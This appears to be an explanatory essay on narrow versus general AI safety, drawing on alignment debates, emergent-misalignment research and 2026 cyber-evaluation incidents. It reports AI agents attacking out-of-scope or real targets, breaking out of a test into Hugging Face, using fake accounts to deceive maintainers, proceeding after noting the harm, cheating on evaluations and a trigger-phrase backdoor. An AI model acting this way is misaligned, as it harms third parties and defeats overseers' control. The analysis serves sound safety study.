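An assistant that understands the winter order better will make fewer literal-minded mistakes, but researchers disagree about how much safer that makes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the problem with a story about the Outcome Pump, a device that can bring about any physically possible outcome. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you set the pump to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each rule you add prevents one bad outcome but leaves others you didn't think of. A human rescuer doesn't need such rules, because blowing up the building wouldn't occur to them. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

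His essay also distinguishes genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent from genies for which no wish is safe. The bearing program is the first kind. A badly worded order could leave the factory with ten thousand surplus bearings, but the program has no way to blow anything up.

In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made part of the problem look easier. He was addressing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had described a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett replied that GPT-4 usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and that he didn't expect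 AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

Barnett distinguished two reasons someone might not do what you want. Your instructions may not capture your intention, or the other person may not want to follow it. He thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 was evidence that the first was not. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, its answer is often about as sensible as an ordinary person's, and people can read and check it. Developers could build such judgements into other systems. Barnett wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

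MIRI's reply, as Barnett summarises it, is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, a point Rob Bensinger made in the title of his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In a note added to his own essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky says his point was that human values are complicated, so a developer would have to get a machine to want a great deal, and not that a superintelligence would be unable to predict those values. An assistant could correctly predict that the manager would object to a bribe and still offer one, if its training had given it some other aim.

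Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different ways a request can fail. The system may misread the request, or it may read it correctly but not act on that reading. Barnett's evidence concerns misreading, and it has grown stronger since 2023 as people have started giving whole projects to language models. It is much weaker evidence that a system will act on what it has understood.

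*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) shows a small, everyday version of the second failure. It tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked most often requested clarification in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. The 60–80% figure overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. But the gap is still large, and Su and Cardie attribute it to training that rewards answers people find helpful and gives little reward for admitting doubt.

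*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that human partners in a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption, while language models sometimes did ask. A person who guesses wrong isn't indifferent to what the speaker wanted, so a model's failure to ask is weak evidence that it doesn't "care" in MIRI's sense.

Training can also narrow the gap. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about every query or ask questions too vague to be useful. They designed a training method with two rewards. The first encourages useful questions. It is higher when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, as measured by a separate, unchanging model. The second teaches the model when to ask, and depends on whether the query was ambiguous. An agent trained by another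 method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering on 83.95% of all vague and clear instructions. These results suggest that today's models often fail to ask because of what their training rewarded. They don't show that a trained system will still follow its user's intention in situations unlike its training, where MIRI expects problems.

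The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a different approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). He would build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence. Such a machine has a reason to ask people questions and to let them stop it, because it can learn about its goal from their responses.

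The value of asking is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the assistant is considering an emergency purchase of spare motors. Buying them gains €10,000 if the manager would approve and loses €20,000 if she wouldn't. If the assistant puts the chance of approval at 70%, buying without asking is worth €1,000 on average (0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 20,000). Asking first is worth €7,000, because the assistant then buys only if she says yes. It should therefore ask unless the interruption costs more than the €6,000 difference. If the chance of approval is 99%, asking is worth only €200 more than buying without asking, and a short delay may cost more than that.

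The assistant's uncertainty protects the factory only if it is roughly accurate. If the assistant is 99% sure and wrong, it will buy the motors without asking and lose €20,000. The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests fall well short of that accuracy, because they acted as readily when a mistake could do lasting damage as when it could not. Nobody has yet shown how to train a large language model so that uncertainty about its user's preferences reliably governs everything it does.

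Even if developers solved that problem, the assistant would need a model of what the manager wants and a sense of how serious a mistake would be. Russell's proposal changes how a system uses its abilities without narrowing them. A developer might instead let one model interpret the manager's instruction and give a much simpler program the power to buy. This would limit the damage a misreading could do, but the factory would still be using a general model.

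## How does a system come to do more than its designer intended?

The general model that orders the factory's spare parts can also write computer code. Whether it does so while ordering parts and whether the manager would allow it are separate questions. People who complain that an AI system "did more than it was supposed to" may mean that it had an extra ability, that it used one, or that it did something it wasn't allowed to do.

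### Ability, tendency and permission

An ability is something a system can do when people ask for it and supply the means. Testers measure it by setting suitable tasks and counting the successes. The result is a minimum estimate of the ability, since a better prompt or a larger budget may produce more successes.

A tendency is how often a system does something in particular circumstances. The assistant might never search the staff records in an ordinary week, but search them for a mechanic's home number in one emergency out of three. A rate therefore means little without a description of the test used to measure it.

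Permission depends on the people in charge. If the factory's contract with a supplier ends at midnight, the assistant loses its permission to order from that supplier, although the model has not changed. Engineers also use "permissions" for the access rights that a computer enforces, which can differ from what people have authorised. If someone forgets to lock the payroll folder, the assistant can open it without being authorised to do so.

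### Chatbots that did unrelated work

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealership, found that its customer-service chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, would write programs in Python. One visitor instructed it to agree with anything the customer said, and it then accepted his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. A month later, a customer trying to trace a parcel got the British chatbot of the parcel company DPD to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. The company blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

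The dealership's chatbot could program because OpenAI had trained the underlying model on code, and the dealership's instructions didn't remove what the model had learned. OpenAI intended the model to write Python, but the dealership had neither sought nor needed that ability, so for the dealership it was unintended.

The Python programs are a direct result of generality. An older chatbot that matches each question to a list of prepared answers can't write a program, however the customer words the request. The one-dollar Tahoe is weaker evidence of generality's effect, because discussing prices is part of selling cars. A narrow sales program that had learned to please customers might have accepted that price too.

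These lapses caused little more than embarrassment because the chatbots could only produce text, and the dealership's chatbot couldn't hand over a car. The factory's assistant can place orders, so a similar lapse there could cost the factory money.

### Cyber skills that came with better programming

OpenAI had sought the ability that surprised the dealership, but sometimes a system develops abilities that even its developer did not specifically train for. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and restricted access to it because it was unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in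 coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Their test procedure makes this explanation plausible. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer, and a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps until it could report a flaw or found none. Programmers repair software in much the same way. To fix a crash, they have to find out which input causes it, and an attacker needs to know that too. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

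The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic also tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets.

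The model also found flaws that nobody had reported, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

Independent tests support the claim about ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when explicitly directed to do so and given network access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached a similar level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such skills increasingly arise as by-products of general progress in areas like programming and autonomy.

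The claim about where the ability came from relies on the developer's own account. The word "explicitly" allows for a good deal of indirect training, since a model trained on large amounts of code is probably also trained on text about security flaws and how people fix them. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar model trained without that material. The ability was also not entirely unforeseen, since Anthropic had been measuring its models' cyber skills regularly. A month earlier, it had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

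Even if Anthropic's account is right, the case shows transfer between closely related skills more clearly than an effect of broad training. A system trained only to write and repair software might have acquired many of the same abilities. This resembles the parity experiment, in which practice on component tasks made a harder task learnable. A developer who builds a narrow programming system could therefore also get an unintended capability, because skill at repairing software is useful for attacking it.

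Progress since April has been quick. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

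AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Defenders can learn something from the result about what current models can do, but not whether OpenAI trained them specifically for such work.

### Narrow training that changed behaviour everywhere

Fine-tuning can also change a model's tendencies in areas unrelated to the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed politics, morality or the future of AI.

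Afterwards, the researchers asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Some of its answers recommended fraud or violence, and some said AI should enslave humanity. Another language model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

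The controls help to show what caused the change. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so programming examples alone were not responsible. Nor did a model fine-tuned on code with the same flaws as the original data, but in which the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The original model seems to have learned from the implication that the assistant was knowingly harming someone who trusted it.

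The researchers also compared the result with a "jailbroken" model, one fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied with far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Training on insecure code had therefore done something other than weaken the model's tendency to refuse. In a further experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but looked normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

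Later researchers reproduced the effect in many models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, even when training adds only a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed. A rank-1 adapter changes one table of weights, *W*, to

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

where *u* and *v* are lists of numbers. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, while the two lists together have 8,000 numbers. For any input *x*, the adapter adds *u* multiplied by the single number *v*·*x*. It can therefore push that layer's output only along one fixed line, more strongly for some inputs than for others. It is striking that so simple a change can affect answers on so many subjects.

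One explanation is that the model already represents something like a malicious character, and that the training data makes it more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews work on "persona vectors", which researchers compute from a network's activations, the numbers it produces internally while processing text. They instruct the model to be evil, then to be kind, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. Narrow fine-tuning moved models in the direction from kind to evil, and this shift could explain their broad misbehaviour.

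Other research suggests that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task. A network trained to write bad code for trusting users can do so by becoming malicious in general, whereas being malicious only about code would require it to learn an additional distinction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

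Zhang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. What the model had learned earlier therefore seems to affect which questions draw misaligned answers. The cause is still disputed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the proposed explanations are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different models and training set-ups.

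The measured rates of misalignment also need caution, because they changed substantially when researchers re-scored identical answers with a different grading model or cut-off. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, which can itself cause a model to give bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore pairs each harmful training dataset with a harmless one and reports ability and coherence alongside misalignment.

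Emergent misalignment depends on generality. A network that can output only a part number, a quantity and a date cannot express views on world government, so bad training data could make it order the wrong bearings but would do no damage beyond ordering. If the factory fine-tunes a general model, it has to consider that training may also affect tendencies it never meant to change. Its old purchase orders are unlikely to resemble the 6,000 examples of concealed sabotage that Betley and colleagues used, so there is no reason to expect an effect as strong as the one they found.

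### Assigned tasks, unauthorised means

A system can also carry out a task by means that nobody allowed. In September 2026, AISI published tests it had run on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. The model had a security task in a simulation, and AISI counted how often it completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on software outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

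These figures combine ability and tendency, because a model completes an attack only if it starts one and succeeds. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had each started an attack in 40% of runs, success rates of 73% and 16% would produce almost exactly the reported figures. Greater skill can't explain the whole gap, since AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often than the other two. But it probably explains some of it, which would fit the later results on the Zero Energy network.

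GPT-6 Astra often asked whether it could attack, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might also be unsure what that reply allowed. AISI then changed the prompt to limit the model to certain named local systems. In a few runs, GPT-6 Astra still went outside that limit and completed an attack on a simulated internet target, which unclear permission doesn't explain.

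AISI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs designed to block this kind of activity. It names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. OpenAI reports that, in its alignment evaluations, the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Both findings could be true, since a model's tendencies depend on the situation and the two organisations tested it in different situations.

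Similar behaviour had already affected real organisations. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. The Japanese article *Why Did 19 Unauthorised Actions Occur?* (Tabuchi, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

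The test instructions did not cover every limit. OpenAI says that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI meant everything outside the simulated networks to be off limits too, but according to Tabuchi, nobody had explicitly forbidden the agents to misuse the internet or deceive people. Vague instructions are a common problem, but most human testers would have understood that they couldn't attack strangers.

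In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the exercise impossible to solve legitimately, which may have encouraged the agents to look elsewhere. But Tabuchi notes that similar behaviour occurred when the exercise had a legitimate solution.

Anthropic's incidents show why it matters whether a model misjudges what it is permitted to do or disregards those limits. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

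Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company. It assumed it was allowed to attack the company because the company was reachable from the exercise network and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Mythos 5 responded differently. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that this was false had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI found similar behaviour when it studied its own incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The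 model often agreed that an attack would be harmful but carried it out anyway.

Other general models behaved much better in the same situation. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, cites an Anthropic experiment that replayed AISI's incident from a chosen point. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In a simulated version of one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These three Claude models are all general-purpose, so generality can't explain the difference between them.

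Generality does help explain what the models could do. A narrow program that scans a network for known flaws could not have invented a false identity or argued with a software maintainer. The agents' autonomy also mattered. In the Anthropic incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody approved the individual steps.

The results are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because all these agents had been told to attack something and the factory's assistant would never receive such an instruction. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further cases as serious as the original four. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

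### Acemoglu's diagnosis

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, blames the way companies train these models. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning pushes models towards high scores on imperfect measures such as user approval and tasks completed. Models can raise those scores by cheating, flattering users or sounding more confident than they should. He compares the models to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes, and he doesn't think the recent incidents show that the models are too advanced to control.

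Companies train one general-purpose model in turn for coding, legal work and mathematics, and each round changes the weights of the whole network. Acemoglu also suspects that each round may "overfit" the model to its new performance measure and distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee, though he says the models are too complex for anyone to know for sure.

The first part has some support from AISI, which found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The Decoder gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, on tasks that had clear rules and an intended solution. Training that rewards success without checking how the model achieved it would produce this pattern, though the test results can't show that it did. Mythos Preview cheated least despite its exceptional cyber skills, which counts against the idea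 that more capable models necessarily cheat more.

Emergent misalignment supports the second part, because it shows that training on one task can damage behaviour on others. But Betley and colleagues trained their model to imitate examples, nearly all of them harmful, rather than rewarding it for a high score. Their result shows that the kind of distortion Acemoglu describes is possible, but not that it caused the incidents of 2026.

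Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single root cause. It did find examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing. If the scores had directly rewarded biased reasoning, it would probably have become more common during training, but it did not. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made it less common. This is evidence against a simple version of Acemoglu's explanation, although the investigation was not independent, because Anthropic was examining its own training.

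Acemoglu recommends simpler measures that are harder to game, and models built for particular fields. He argues in the same essay, also published by Social Europe, that if developers optimise a model for legal work and people use it only for that, its efforts to score well shouldn't cause wider problems.

A simple measure can be easy to game. An ordering assistant judged only on preventing line stoppages could score perfectly by filling the warehouse with bearings. A better measure would also count the cost of stock, but it would be more complicated. The recommendation to specialise also has two versions. Acemoglu mentions models created for one field, but considers it more realistic to build applications that use only some of a general model's capabilities. The dealership's chatbot was supposed to be such an application, but its makers still had to stop it from using the model's other capabilities.

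### The case for blaming engineering

Some observers see the incidents mainly as failures of basic security. AISI had given powerful agents open internet access and disabled the classifiers meant to block attacks. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that it was "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, whose writers claim no special knowledge of computer science, makes a similar case about the Hugging Face incident. It blames impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, disabled safeguards, a poorly secured test environment and training that rewarded undetected cheating.

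Anthropic accepts a large part of this. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, blamed operational security as well as the models' reasoning and willingness to do harm. By September, after replaying the transcripts and examining the models' internal activations, the company said it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe.

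Better isolation would have protected the victims, but its absence doesn't explain why models behaved so differently under the same conditions. In the replay experiment, every model started from the same point in the transcript, and one attacked in 83% of runs while the others attacked in at most 13%. In the factory, a lock on the payroll folder would keep the assistant out, but the manager would still want to know why it had tried to open the folder.

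Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added one. AISI used information from earlier incidents to design its tests of GPT-6 Astra, but says finding kinds of failure that no previous model has shown is an open technical problem.

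## Is a narrow system safer than a general one?

The simplest argument for narrow systems is that they have fewer dangerous abilities. The factory's narrow ordering model could not invent false identities, as the agents did in the summer of 2026, and anyone who stole it would gain only a program for ordering bearings.

A narrow system can still do harm with the abilities it has. A faulty ordering model could spend a factory's annual budget on seals. But the factory knows in advance what kind of loss to expect, so it can cap the size of each order.

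### How many situations there are to test

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) notes that stable products built for specific purposes are well suited to extensive testing before release. Suppose the narrow ordering model receives four facts about a part: the stock (200 possible values), the weekly use (50), the delivery time in weeks (12) and whether the supplier is open. That makes 240,000 situations for each part, or 120 million for 500 parts. At a thousand a second, a computer could check them all in about 33 hours, using a simple formula to flag any order that is far too large or too small.

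A system that accepts any request in English has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ requests would remain. At a billion tests a second, checking them would take more than 10²³ years. Many of the answers would also be letters or plans, which no formula can mark right or wrong.

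But testers don't have to try everything. If they draw 3,000 requests at random and the system handles all of them correctly, they can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand. This holds no matter how many possible requests there are, so the size of the input set isn't a problem in itself.

However, the test requests must resemble the ones the system will receive. For the narrow model, the factory can draw them from its past orders. Nobody has a representative sample of what people might ask a general model, and an attacker will deliberately look for a request that makes it fail. A failure rate of one in a thousand may also be too high. At forty orders a day, it means one bad order every 25 days, which the factory could tolerate if the worst outcome were surplus seals.

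Autonomy also makes testing harder. A system that acts for hours has to respond to the results of its earlier actions, so each step multiplies the situations it could meet. Even for a system with one narrow job, if each of ten steps has 100 possible outcomes, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences.

### Looking inside, and acting alone

A narrow system may be easier to inspect, but only if it is also simple. An engineer could write the rules for ordering seals as a one-page table that the manager can read. Deep Blue was just as narrow, but as Yudkowsky points out in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, the full reason for one of its moves was a search through billions of possible continuations. Drexler accepts that today's training methods tend to produce black boxes, and he would rely more on controlling each one's inputs and outputs. If an ordering model has never received any text, the engineer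 can tell without looking inside it that it can't read contracts.

A narrow system is also unlikely to have the skills to act independently of its owners for long. It would probably have to find a security flaw, copy itself to another computer, obtain computing time and avoid detection. A chess engine can't do any of these things, however well it plays. The argument is weaker for a narrow programming system, because repairing software takes similar skills to breaking into it.

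### Narrow tools for biology

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of the task they perform. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, that predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines, but they could also help someone design something harmful. The tools don't need to converse, plan or write code to do this.

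*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on language models and biological tools, describes the steps that lead to a biological attack. An attacker needs an idea, must turn it into biological data such as a genome, and must then make, test and release a living organism. A design tool helps mainly with the early steps. According to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the review essentially concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk.

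The post argues that the situation has changed quickly since then. But its main example is a newspaper investigation in which publicly available chatbots, which are general models, gave clear instructions on making and using biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* distinguishes two dangers. Language models spread competence, because they can combine knowledge from many sources and solve specific problems for people who know what to ask. But creating the new and dangerous organisms that people fear most would require the specialised tools.

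An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose an attack takes four independent steps, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of completing each. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A narrow tool that made one step certain would raise it to one in 1,000. A general assistant that doubled the chance at every step would raise it to one in 625, so modest help with every step would be more dangerous than complete help with one. But if one of the steps were designing a new organism, and the attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the assistant would still multiply the overall chance by 16, while a narrow tool that made that step certain would multiply it by a million.

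General and narrow systems are also starting to work together. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects biologists to ask AI agents questions, and the agents to run a suite of narrow biological tools and explain the results in ordinary language. That would remove one of the protections narrow tools have had, the training needed to use them well.

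A narrow system is safer than a general one only if its field is fairly harmless. Ordering spare parts is such a field, but a regulator who exempted every narrow system from scrutiny would exempt some of the most dangerous systems.

### Orders that nobody should follow literally

If the manufacturer recalls a batch of bearings because they can shatter, the factory's program will still order fifty of them when fewer than twenty remain in stock. Similarly, a commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* observes that a calculator will answer that two plus two is four whether or not the answer will harm the person who asked.

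A general assistant that had read the recall notice could stop the order and tell the manager. It might do so even if nobody had explained recalls to it, because its training text would have described many. Drexler gives the example of a driving system that has learned only from roads. It may have no model of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. He takes this as a reason to give the car a separate component with wide knowledge of how people behave, so even his modular design draws on experience from outside driving.

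*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that records of routine work leave out the worst mistakes because experienced people avoid them. A system that has learned only from those records may do something absurd as soon as conditions become unusual, even though it never acts by itself.

But a general model doesn't always use its knowledge. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, and the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted almost as readily when a mistake could do lasting damage. Wide knowledge lets a system recognise a harmful order, which the narrow program cannot do, but a person who reads the recall notices may be a more reliable safeguard for a factory.

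### Drexler's services

If narrow systems are safer but people want general capability, one answer is to supply it through many narrow systems, an approach Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. He argues that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that as developers automate those tasks, they will eventually have a service that can build new services on request. The whole collection can then take on any job, although no single system in it can. Drexler summarised this as "Automated service development is general intelligence" on a slide for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

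If the factory needed certificates of origin, for instance, the manager would ask a development service to build, test and deliver a program that prepares them. The ordering model wouldn't change, so the factory wouldn't have to test it again. Other services would coordinate the specialist programs, much as a web shop's software passes an order to separate programs for payment and delivery.

Drexler thinks a service can have a narrow function without having narrow knowledge. The best translator might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology. But its task ends once the text is translated, and a developer who optimised the system for both quality and speed would remove any computation that didn't improve the translation. This is a reasonable account of what such training rewards. But the general language models that now translate letters were trained differently, and they can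 do many other things.

Learning can also happen centrally. Self-driving cars send driving data to a development centre, which improves the software and tests it before updating every car. If a thousand factories used the same ordering service and its developer corrected each new error promptly, any one factory would have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the first to encounter a given error. Prompt correction matters because identical systems can make the same mistake within hours of each other.

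The services model already faces competition from integrated systems. Drexler asked in 2019 why anyone would expect an advantage from training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks, when researchers had trouble getting learning to transfer even between similar games. For tasks that involve text, the answer now is that a language model learns thousands of them together, and its developer can sell it to everyone.

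An integrated system can also keep details that separate services would lose. A supplier might mention at the end of an email that the firm is moving to new premises in March. A narrow email reader would pass on only the price and delivery date, so the ordering service would have no information about possible delays in March. A general assistant that had read the whole email could allow for them. Designers can make the services share more information, but they have to know in advance which details will be useful.

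Drexler answers complaints about the cost of separate services by arguing that engineers build complex products by combining components, not by dividing up a universal machine. This describes part of current practice quite well, since today's agents call search engines, calculators and databases. But a general model usually selects which of these to call, so the arrangement has lost much of the safety Drexler wanted from it.

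Another objection is that the services together may behave like an agent, even if none of them is one. Suppose a factory's purchasing service orders 10% more bearings than forecast each month as a reserve, and its forecasting service treats last month's orders as a measure of demand. Each service would pass its own tests, but together they would triple the factory's orders within a year, even if its machines used no more bearings than before. From outside, the factory would seem to have a system for hoarding bearings, though nobody designed one.

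Twenty services form 190 pairs that could interact in a similar way, and even more chains of three or more. Drexler himself warns that coupled services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he wants more research on avoiding it. The bearing loop is a mild case because it follows no plan and a spending limit would stop it. Services that could plan and adapt would be harder to predict.

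He also accepts that a service able to build any other service could build a dangerous one, including a fully autonomous general agent. The advantage is that someone would have to ask for it, and the operator could refuse. A general model already has the ability before any customer asks.

### Breadth and autonomy in real systems

Several of these arguments mix breadth with autonomy, although there are familiar systems with every combination of the two:

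| | A person decides what to do with each result | The system acts without approval of each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold, Stockfish, the route finder in Google Maps | High-frequency trading programs, robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars |
| **General-purpose** | ChatGPT answering questions | Claude Code or Codex working unattended on a project |

The columns shade into each other, and in one discussion on LessWrong people couldn't agree whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent.

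Each part of the table carries different risks. AlphaFold's developers have to think mainly about who uses the results. A trading program can lose a fortune before anyone reacts, and Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital as unsurprising for that reason. A chatbot that takes no actions can still give a criminal instructions or mislead its user. The July attack on Hugging Face needed both breadth and autonomy.

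A system's column is also much easier to change than its row. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools and letting it run in a loop, without retraining it. No comparable change would turn Stockfish into a system that writes letters.

### Tools and agents

A well-known dispute over AI safety was about whether a system acts on its results, although people often cite it in arguments about how general a system is. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result.

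Karnofsky proposed building even very advanced AI this way. His "tool-AGI" would use a fixed set of data to calculate which action best achieves some aim, then explain the action and its likely consequences. If it needed more data, it would report this and leave people to collect it. *Tools versus agents*, another LessWrong post, illustrates the appeal with a system that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but anyone shown both would choose the second.

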